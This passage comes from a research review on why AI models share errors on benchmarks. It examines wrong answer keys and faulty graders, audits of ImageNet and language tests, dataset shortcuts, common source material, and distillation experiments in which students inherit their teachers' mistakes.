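Both measures rise steeply even though the models' real errors never become more alike. CAPA without probabilities rises too, from 0.07 at 70 percent accuracy to 0.47 at 95 percent. This happens because the number of questions with wrong answer keys stays the same while the models make fewer real errors, so the wrong keys account for a growing share of the measured errors.

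Wrong keys also limit how far the all-wrong rate can fall as more models are added. When an open-ended question has a wrong key, no competent model is likely to give the recorded answer, so the question has the same effect as the items in Chen's calculation that every model gets wrong.

### Whether the leaderboard trends survive

Kim and colleagues scored models against the published answer keys. When they discuss the limits of their measure, they mention near-correct answers and unequal difficulty, but not errors in the keys. Whether such errors could have produced their trend depends on how many there are.

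Estimates differ on the error rate of MMLU, the test behind the HELM figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a rate of about 6.7 percent, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched a sample of MMLU questions with MMLU-Redux, a version that experts rechecked. The experts had marked 9 of the 373 matching questions (2.4 percent) as flawed.

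By a rough calculation, wrong answer keys could account for roughly a third to two thirds of the rise in the same-wrong-answer rate from weak to strong pairs on HELM. The calculation assumes that weak pairs have accuracies of about 60 percent and strong pairs about 80 percent, as estimated earlier, and that when both models are really wrong, they give the same answer equally often at both levels. The rate is 52 percent for weak pairs and, according to Kim and colleagues' regression, 74 percent for strong pairs. If 6.7 percent of the keys are wrong, they would raise the rate from 52 percent for weak pairs to about 66 percent for strong ones. If 2.4 percent are wrong, the rate would rise only to about 60 percent.

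Wrong answer keys matter much less on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models miss about half the questions and real errors far outnumber wrong keys. If 5 percent of the MMLU-Pro keys were wrong, then by the same calculation the wrong keys would account for only about 1 point of the 6-point rise.

For the same reason, wrong keys are unlikely to explain much of the trend that Goel and colleagues found on that leaderboard. With ten options and 5 percent wrong keys, CAPA would rise from about 0.01 at 30 percent accuracy to 0.05 at 60 percent. Wrong keys would also be concentrated among the questions that most models miss and would raise CAPA there, but when Goel and colleagues checked the effect of difficulty, CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

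Wrong labels and faulty grading therefore probably explain only part of the leaderboard trends of 2025. They would be a much bigger problem if these studies were repeated with the best models of late 2026, because those models make so few real errors on such tests that wrong answer keys could account for most of their apparent errors.

### What audits of ImageNet found

Researchers first noticed the problem in image classification. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier audits. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspect labels, paid people to check them, and found that more than 5.8 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 test labels were wrong. In 2022, for *When does dough become a bagel?*, experts reviewed 676 answers that had been marked wrong, from two of the best classifiers of the time. In 298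 cases (44 percent), the model's answer was correct, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

Many of ImageNet's labels are incomplete rather than wrong. About a fifth of the images show several kinds of object, but each has only one label. One photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, and its label is "ox", so a classifier that answers "barn" is marked wrong. Some categories also overlap. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, which includes most African elephants.

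Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 classifiers. Missing labels explained up to 60 percent of a model's apparent errors. This share rose with accuracy, so the first half of the mechanism in the example above also occurs in real models.

Faulty labels explain why models fail on the same images more easily than they explain why models give the same wrong answer. When a label is wrong, accurate models converge on the one right answer, and all of them are marked wrong. When a label is incomplete, one model may answer "barn" and another "fence". Both are marked wrong, which raises κ but not the same-wrong-answer rate. Peychev and colleagues also found that the absolute number of errors due to missing labels first rose with accuracy and then fell. They attribute the fall to models having learned which of several objects ImageNet's labellers tend to choose,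 so that their answers match the label more often.

Meding and colleagues provide the main evidence against label errors as a general explanation. They compared the suspect labels from the 2021 audit with the "impossible" images, which nearly all their models got wrong, and concluded that label errors had "only a minor influence" on that group.

Their own counts allow for a larger effect from wrong labels. The audit's algorithm flagged 5,440 suspect labels. Of these, 2,643 belonged to images that some of the 11 diverse models got right and others got wrong, which leaves 2,797 for the trivial and impossible images together. Most of these probably belonged to impossible images, since a label that every model agrees with is unlikely to look suspect. There were about 5,750 impossible images, so up to 49 percent of them may have had a suspect label. However, people confirmed only a little over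 half of the suspect labels as wrong. If the same proportion holds for the impossible images, wrong labels would explain about a quarter of them.

That share is more than minor, but it leaves most of the impossible images unexplained. Meding and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can miss wrong labels, so the true share could be higher. Their random-noise images are stronger evidence that high error consistency can arise without label errors. The researchers generated each of these images from its category, so no label can be wrong, yet κ was about as high as on ImageNet.

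### What audits of language tests found

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model built mainly for Arabic, contains the largest recent audit. The model's developers collected the questions that at least one of several strong models got wrong, then had three frontier models review each question and its recorded answer. The developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3 percent. The removal rate ranged from 0.6 percent on a test of Arab culture to 18.2 percent on a medical test. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the three reviewing models flagged the recorded answer, rather than the question or the options, as the problem.

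So an average of about 5 percent looks realistic, but a single test can be several times worse. The method cannot find a wrong answer in the key if all the strong models gave that same answer, and its reviewers are language models, which may share the misconceptions of the models they check.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, used human experts instead. Physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six tests, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. They asked whether each question was well posed, whether the recorded answer was right, and whether the model's answer was really wrong. They then corrected the grading and repaired or excluded faulty questions. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol over several attempts:

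| Test | Questions before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The experts examined 152 cases from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics in which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 148 to the test or the grader and four to the model.

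The results for PRISM-Physics show how much apparent shared failure such faults can create. Before the corrections, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20, 24 and 24 of the 100 questions in at least one of four attempts. Those add up to 68, so at least 32 questions were solved by none of them. After the corrections, 74 questions remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed only three of them in all four attempts, so at most three were solved by none of the models.

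The audit did not study shared errors, though, and its figures don't carry over directly. For four of the tests, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, so they could not find wrong answer keys that had given it credit for wrong answers. They also did not report how often the three models gave the same answer. The 97 percent share of faults covers only one very strong model's apparent failures on three tests, two of which had unusually poor graders. A weaker model would have had many more real errors.

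Faulty items can also spread from one test to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that errors in the answer keys of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had reappeared unchanged in later tests built from those two. If two related tests show the same rise in shared errors, one set of wrong answer keys may therefore explain both.

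### When the grader is at fault

Graders caused many of the false failures in physics. PHYBench scores a formula by how much editing it would take to turn it into the recorded answer. For the tension in a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the recorded answer of √6P/18, but the grader gave it no credit. Any other model that left its answer in the same form would also have received no credit.

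Grading also explains most of the change on CritPt. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the full set of 70 questions was 32.3 percent. On the 56 questions that the experts audited, it scored 82.6 percent before they repaired any of them, when a different grader checked its answers against the experts' own solutions.

A grader can also penalise a style of answer, whatever the question. Chen's first grading program, later replaced, took the first letter it found as the model's choice, which failed on models that write at length. Its accuracy figure for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points. A fault like this makes wordy models appear to share errors with one another but not with terse models, which could be mistaken for a similarity between model families.

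Cut-off answers cause a similar problem. When Chen asked science questions without answer options, some models used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Chen repeated those questions with limits up to eight times as large. Otherwise, several models would have returned blank answers to the hardest questions, which need the most reasoning, and those blanks would have counted as joint failures.

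Chen's paper reports no audit of the 17 mathematics problems that all 67 models missed, so wrong answer keys or faulty grading could still explain why there were more such problems than pairwise correlations predict. That explanation is less likely for the programming problems, because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models still failed five of those 63. The check rules out a grader that rejects every program, but not one that rejects some correct programs.

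### Six unanimous errors on GPQA

Liu examined every case in which a panel of four models from different developers agreed on an answer that the grader rejected. There were none among 530 mathematics problems and six among the 198 questions of GPQA, the graduate-level science test:

| Question | Panel's answer | Recorded answer | Liu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity at two points of a titration | The same two values, in a sentence | 4.26; 8.52 | Grading fault |
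| Which physics statements are true | 1, 2, and 4 | 1, 2, 4 | Grading fault |
| Enthalpy of formation of a compound | 1,900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g | Real error |
| What an absorption line reveals | An answer based on the 21 cm line of hydrogen | Cold atomic interstellar medium | Real error |
| Revolutions in a particle accelerator | 2,500 | 3,536 | Real error |
| Product of a fluorination reaction | The compound without its full spatial description | The compound with it | Real error |

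Liu attributes each of the four real errors to a convention or habit that all the models share, such as reporting enthalpy per mole. If Liu is right, these errors support the strongest of the error claims, that models fail for the same reason. The accelerator question fits this explanation well. The recorded answer is √2 times the panel's answer, so the models must have set up the problem differently from the key rather than made a stray arithmetic mistake.

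But models can share a convention without being wrong. The two enthalpy figures are the same quantity in different units, as Liu notes, so the panel's answer is an error only if the question called for a value per gram. Liu does not describe an independent solution to the accelerator problem, so the missing factor of √2 could be a mistake in the key. The number of real shared errors may be four or fewer.

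These few cases matter a lot to anyone who relies on unanimous answers. All four models agreed on only about 26 GPQA questions, so six errors give an error rate of about 23 percent. If only Liu's four errors are real, the rate is about 15 percent.

Other grading faults may remain among the questions where the panel disagreed. According to Liu's paper, GPQA is graded by option letter, but the answers in these six cases are written out. The panel scored 36.9 percent overall, while the best model in Chen's study scored 84.6 percent on a multiple-choice version. If the grader treated two wordings of one right answer as different, it would have counted the models as wrong and in disagreement, so the case would not have appeared among the six.

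### Separating wrong keys from real shared errors

No study has yet measured error convergence before and after a full correction of the keys. The audits suggest how to do it:

1. Select items on which several models give the same rejected answer, and add a random sample of all other items, including those that every model apparently got right.
2. Regrade the answers by hand, allowing for equivalent formulas, units and wordings, and repeat any question where a model's answer was cut off.
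3. Have experts solve each selected item without seeing the key or the models' answers. Where possible, confirm the result by calculation, by running a program or from a published source.
4. Record whether the key is wrong, the question has more than one defensible answer, the grader failed, or the models were wrong.
5. Correct the keys, remove questions that no one can repair, and recalculate κ and the same-wrong-answer rate for weak and strong pairs. Use the random sample to estimate how many faults remain among the items that the experts did not check.

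The random sample matters because an audit of shared failures alone can only reduce the measured similarity. It would never find a question where the answer key is wrong and two models both matched it by making the same mistake.

Expert time is the main cost, and Land and Bikel offer a way to decide which items to check first. They fitted a curve to the answers of 114 models on each item:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) × S(θ)

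Here θ is the model's ability, S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. For a hard item, d should be close to 1 if the key is right, but close to 0 if the key is wrong, because strong models should match a wrong key less often than weak ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item both ways and flagged those for which d = 0 fitted better.

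GPT-5.4 classified the items using the assessments of several other strong models. By its verdicts, 81 percent of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent of those with a clear verdict had a wrong key. Counting how many of all the models disagreed with the key did worse, at 73.5 percent. These figures show how well the method predicts the judgment of strong models, which may differ from whether the key is actually wrong. The method also cannot rank an item on which every model gives the same answer, because the curve needs some variation to fit.

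Strong models might choose the same rejected answer because the key is wrong or because their errors have converged. In the example at the start of this section, two models with 95 percent accuracy gave the same rejected answer on 46 questions, and the key was wrong in 98 percent of those cases. That share was so high only because the models' real errors were independent. If the models had shared every real error, they would have given the same rejected answer on about 97 questions, and only about half of those keys would have been wrong. Treating agreement as proof of a wrong key therefore assumes that errors have not converged, which is the point in dispute.

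In practice, the answer key is often right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined tests of cybersecurity knowledge and flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An automated check of about 1,000 of these questions against outside sources found the key wrong in 23.8 percent of cases and right in 65.4 percent. Most of the rest were uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and found two mistakes and two cases that the sources could not settle. In this field, most of the errors shared by a majority of models were real mistakes by the models, but agreement was still a good reason to check the key.

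*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats agreement among all seven of its runs on an answer marked wrong as a reason to review the label, but not as evidence that the label is wrong, since models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Its researchers checked three suspicious GPQA questions by hand and found independent support for the view that one had a wrong answer key. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

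Real shared errors will also be rare once the answer keys are correct. Two models with 95 percent accuracy and independent errors would both fail on 2.5 of every 1,000 questions. Estimating how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail, to within about 12 percentage points, would take 60 such failures, and collecting those would take 24,000 questions with reliable keys.

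## Dataset artifacts and shared training as an explanation

If the answer key is right and two models still choose the same wrong answer, their training may be the cause. On the bus question, both models might answer 45 km/h because averaging the two speeds gave the right answer to most two-speed problems in their training data. Alternatively, both might have learned from web pages that explain average speed incorrectly, or one might have learned from solutions the other wrote.

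If models make the same errors because they learned the same shortcut, those errors should depend more on the training data than on the models' design. Models with different designs should fail on the same examples when trained on one dataset, and models with the same design should agree less when trained on datasets with different regularities. Models that share a shortcut should also change their answers when researchers remove or reverse the cue it relies on.

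A false belief that is common in books and on the web should appear in models from unrelated developers, since they train on much of the same text. Their wrong answers should tend toward the errors common in that text, on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

If imitation causes shared errors, a student model should repeat mistakes that only its teacher makes, and should share more errors with that teacher than with an equally accurate model it did not learn from. The explanations can also combine, because a model that learns from another model's text may pick up its shortcuts and false beliefs.

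### Same data or same design

An early test of the shortcut explanation comes from image classification. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model-vs-human benchmark and also compared its classifiers with one another. On sketches, most of the models made highly consistent errors, regardless of their architecture or whether their main training used labels. The researchers suggested that models trained on similar data find the same shortcuts, and that a more flexible design doesn't prevent this because it can use those shortcuts too.

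They compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with four others. One was another ResNet-50 that had learned from Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a painting replaces each image's texture. The other three had learned from ordinary ImageNet but had different designs. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, the vision transformer is a more flexible design, and BagNet-9 can use only tiny patches of an image. The table gives the error consistency (κ) of each with the standard ResNet-50:

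| Test images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Vision transformer | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Stylized images | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Changing the training data lowered κ more than switching to VGG-16 did on all five kinds of image. The difference on silhouettes was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance with only 160 images. Silhouettes lack texture, so models can't use a texture shortcut on them, but this probably doesn't explain the small difference, because edge drawings also lack texture and showed the largest difference.

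The second prediction was that ResNet-50 would agree much more with the flexible transformer than with the constrained BagNet-9. It did, except on cue-conflict images, where agreement was 0.48 with the transformer and 0.44 with BagNet-9. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to find the same rule for those images, or that the shortcut hypothesis may be wrong.

This is causal evidence that training data affect which errors networks share, because the same network design was trained on two datasets. The size of the effect is less clear. Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, and a network trained on stylized images has an advantage on stylized test images. If that network got 90 percent of them right and the ordinary network got 40 percent, κ could not exceed 0.14, so the 0.09 in the table may reflect little more than the difference in accuracy. The comparison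 with BagNet-9 has the same problem if BagNet-9's restricted view makes it much less accurate.

The result is also compatible with the finding by Meding and colleagues that κ stayed near 0.7 when two networks learned from separate halves of ImageNet. Both halves contained the same regularities, whereas Stylized-ImageNet changes them. Two models may therefore share errors without sharing any training examples, if their examples come from similar collections. This agrees with the larger comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, in which errors overlapped least when the datasets differed, though the training method often differed too.

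Language tests also contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Niven and Kao that used a test in which a model must choose which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. The language model BERT scored up to 77 percent, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" were more common in the right answers, and that cues of this kind accounted for the whole result. When they balanced the cues across right and wrong answers, all the models they tested fell to chance.

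Niven and Kao did not measure how much the models' errors overlapped, but two models that both rely on the word "not" will both get an item wrong when the word points to the wrong statement. If the test has the same regularity as the training data, these items are a minority, and the shortcut mostly raises the score.

### Beliefs from common source material

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) examined errors that may come from shared source material. Four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The questions included whether a script runs from right to left, whether it began as pictures and whether it is used for religion. Accuracy ranged from 74.5 to 81.5 percent.

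All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If every question had been equally hard and the models' errors had been independent, there would have been only about five such cases. The errors mostly consisted of crediting a script with a feature that the answer key says it lacks:

| Question | All four wrongly answered "yes" | All four wrongly answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
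| Is the script used for religion? | 75 | 0 |
| The other nine questions | 62 | 35 |
| Total | 137 | 35 |

Fukui attributes this to the texts all the models learn from. Widely available writing describes the sacred uses of well-known scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic, but contains little about the everyday uses of obscure ones. A model given an unfamiliar script may then treat it as religious, ancient or pictorial. In support of this, the models agreed closely about which features they misjudged (rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98), but less about which scripts were familiar (0.37 to 0.58).

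Common source material would produce this pattern, but the study did not trace any wrong answer to a training text. Imitation between the companies' models could also produce the agreement, as could a general tendency to answer "yes" to the religion question.

The surplus of wrong "yes" answers on the other nine questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fukui compares the 62 and 35 cases with an even split and finds that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But an even split is the right comparison only if "yes" and "no" are equally common in the answer key. If 64 percent of the answers in the key were "no", models equally prone to both errors would produce about the split Fukui observed.

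Some of the 172 answers counted as errors are probably not wrong. The answer key lists Arabic and hiragana as having no diacritics, yet Arabic has vowel marks and hiragana has small strokes that change a consonant. It also lists Proto-Sinaitic, an ancestor of the alphabet, as not having begun as pictures, though scholars generally derive its letters from them. Fukui defends the key's "no" on religious use for the Mongolian and Manchu scripts because neither is primarily religious, but concedes that people used both extensively to copy Buddhist scriptures. A model asked only whether the script is used for religion could reasonably answer "yes". A language model also helped to code the database behind the key.

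Fukui recalculated the results without the religion question, and the models' agreement in which features they misjudged hardly changed. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed question, but this doesn't validate the remaining answers.

Other possible cases also lack evidence tying a particular wrong answer to training text. Liu attributed some unanimous errors on GPQA to shared conventions, such as reporting enthalpy per mole, but did not look for the convention in training text. The Japanese quiz study found that models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, which links failure to training text but does not explain why models would give a particular wrong answer.

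Properly tracing an error to training data would require models whose training text is public. Researchers could count the passages that state the false answer and those that state the right one, then check whether the models give the more common answer. To establish causation, they would have to train new models with the false passages removed, or with an invented falsehood added to some of the training sets.

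### What instruction tuning and architecture suggest

Goel and colleagues looked for signs of shared training among the models in their leaderboard study. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, or trained further on example requests and suitable responses. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among base models, on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard.

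Their suggested explanation is that developers may have used similar instruction datasets. They did not compare the datasets, so this remains a guess.

They also checked whether an unusual architecture makes a model less similar to others. A transformer compares each word with the earlier ones directly, while Mamba, a less common design, carries a running summary of the text forward. Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model from the Falcon3 family with a Falcon3 transformer, and compared both with two transformers of similar size and accuracy from other developers:

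| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.16 |

They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not be enough to make models diverse. The higher values for tuned models support their conclusion about fine-tuning. But in both versions, the Falcon transformer was more than twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon Mamba was, which suggests that architecture matters too. Kim and colleagues' regression also suggests this, since a shared architecture predicted slightly more matching errors than a shared developer did. Neither result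 isolates the effect of architecture, because models with different architectures may also differ in training data.

All of these values are low. The base pairs are barely above independence, and even the most similar tuned pair is far below the maximum of 1. Taken at face value, they mean there is little shared error to explain.

However, low confidence lowers CAPA even for identical models. If two copies of a model give their favourite of ten options a 30 percent probability, divide the rest evenly and are right 30 percent of the time, their CAPA is only 0.05. If they give the same favourites 60 percent, it is 0.30. Instruction tuning can change a model's confidence, so both the difference between the two columns and the steeper trend among tuned models may partly reflect confidence rather than more similar mistakes. Repeating both comparisons with the version of CAPA that ignores probabilities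 would show how much confidence contributes.

### Distillation experiments

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Developers use it to get a cheap model that performs nearly as well as an expensive one. Training on text that another model wrote has a similar effect. Researchers can directly test whether distillation explains shared errors by training the same student with and without a teacher.

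*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) tests distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, on a problem in particle physics. The models had to decide whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. The researchers paired each of six teachers with each of five kinds of student, making 30 pairs. Each student learned partly from the correct labels and partly from its teacher's probabilities, while a control version learned from the labels alone.

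In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the control did. The difficulty of the jets cannot explain this, because both versions classified the same ones. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that did not come from a top quark, a student was also more likely to make the mistake if its own teacher had made it.

Distillation still removed many more false alarms than it added. It also made students of different designs more alike. Agarwal and colleagues divided the jets into ten groups by the teacher's confidence. After distillation from one teacher, two such students gave almost the same average probabilities in every group. So a common teacher can make models both more accurate and more similar. If many developers train on the output of the best available models, agreement will rise with accuracy even if accuracy does not itself make models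 alike.

Whether a language model picks up a particular mistake from a teacher model depends on how it learns from that teacher. In experiments covering four model families, Li, Jiang and colleagues (*ErrOPD*, 2026) trained teachers to make an error that their students almost never made. Each model had to score eight items in a list, and the faulty teachers stopped one item early in about 20 percent of their responses.

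When students trained on text the teachers had written, their error rates rose by 19 to 23 percentage points, to about the teachers' level. The researchers also tested two forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher guides it word by word. Forward KL trains the student towards the word the teacher would have chosen at each point, and it raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points. Reverse KL rewards the student's own words according to how much more probability the teacher gives them than the student does. With the same short training, it raised the error rate by less than 0.05 points.

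The difference arises because reverse KL can reward only what the student already does. Let p be the student's probability of making the error at a given point and q the teacher's. In a simplified analysis, the push towards the error is proportional to

forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the push is about 50 times stronger under forward KL. If p is 0.02, it is less than four times as strong. To test this account, the researchers increased the size of the reverse-KL update at the point where the error occurs. The students then learned the error. The formula did not correctly predict how fast this happened, however.

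Reverse KL also passed on the error quickly to students that already made it in as few as 0.1 to 0.3 percent of their responses. One student that started at 1.3 percent came to make the error about as often as its teacher. Longer training produced the error in some runs even when the student started without it. This kind of distillation may therefore more readily strengthen weaknesses that two models already share than introduce new ones.

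Standard tests can miss such shared errors because they often use greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most likely next word. In one model family, the students' greedy responses were nearly perfect, but about a fifth of their randomly sampled responses contained the teacher's error.

The teachers and students in these experiments came from the same families, and the researchers had planted the errors. Goel and colleagues studied models from different developers and errors that no one had planted. They trained larger models on small models' labels for two-option questions and, for comparison, separately trained them on the correct labels. On new questions that the small model got wrong and the correctly trained model got right, the larger model trained on the small model's labels gave the same wrong answer about 28 percent of the time.

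Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, since training on a different set of correct labels also changed about 10 percent of answers. The questions may also have been harder than average. Even so, the result suggests that the larger models picked up errors from the labels. This happened about as often whether the two models came from the same developer or different ones. As in the physics experiment, learning from another model still helped overall, raising the larger models' accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the 79.2 percent of the models that had labelled the questions.

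A model trained to imitate another doesn't always acquire all of its abilities. Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. CLIP handled distorted images much better than an ordinary ResNet-50, but the network trained on its labels was no more robust than an ordinary one. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also describes how a student model can match a flawed teacher more closely without becoming more accurate.

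### How much each explanation accounts for

The causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the training. Networks trained on different kinds of images shared fewer errors, and student models learned their teachers' mistakes. The evidence from instruction tuning, the Mamba comparison, Kim and colleagues' regressions and the writing-systems study is correlational, so models that differed in one respect may also have differed in others.

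For image classifiers, regularities in the training data are the best-supported explanation, though the main test used only one alternative dataset and did not match the networks for accuracy. For language models, imitation has the strongest experimental support. The experiments cannot show how much imitation occurs among leading models, because developers rarely disclose all the sources of their training data. No published experiment appears to have varied how much training text two language models share and then measured how similar their errors were.

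Known shared origins, such as a common developer, explain only a small part of the matching errors on leaderboards. On the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied, models gave the same wrong answer 27 to 29 percentage points more often than chance, and a shared developer added only 2 to 7 points. The rest could come from training on the same source material, companies imitating one another, tempting wrong options or errors in the answer keys. Shared source material is a plausible explanation because nearly every developer uses it, but it has the weakest direct evidence.

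The three explanations also differ in whether they predict errors to converge as models improve. Shortcuts could make models' errors more or less similar. A more flexible model may find a shortcut that a weaker one missed, but a still better model may learn the intended skill and stop making the error that the shortcut caused.

If models share false beliefs, they should agree on a larger share of their joint errors as they become more accurate. Suppose all models have learned the same falsehood on 5 percent of four-option questions, and otherwise err independently and choose wrong options at random. Two models that are each 57 percent accurate overall will give the same wrong answer on about 50 percent of the questions they both miss. At 86 percent accuracy, the figure is about 90 percent. Wrong answer keys produce nearly the same pattern, so the only way to distinguish the two explanations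 is to check the keys.

Imitation can explain why errors grow more similar as accuracy rises only if stronger models learn more from one another, or from the same teachers, than weaker models do. That depends on how developers work rather than on capability. If imitation is the main cause, strong models with no teacher in common should have less similar errors than equally strong models that share one, and error similarity should rise much less with accuracy among models trained without any output from other models.
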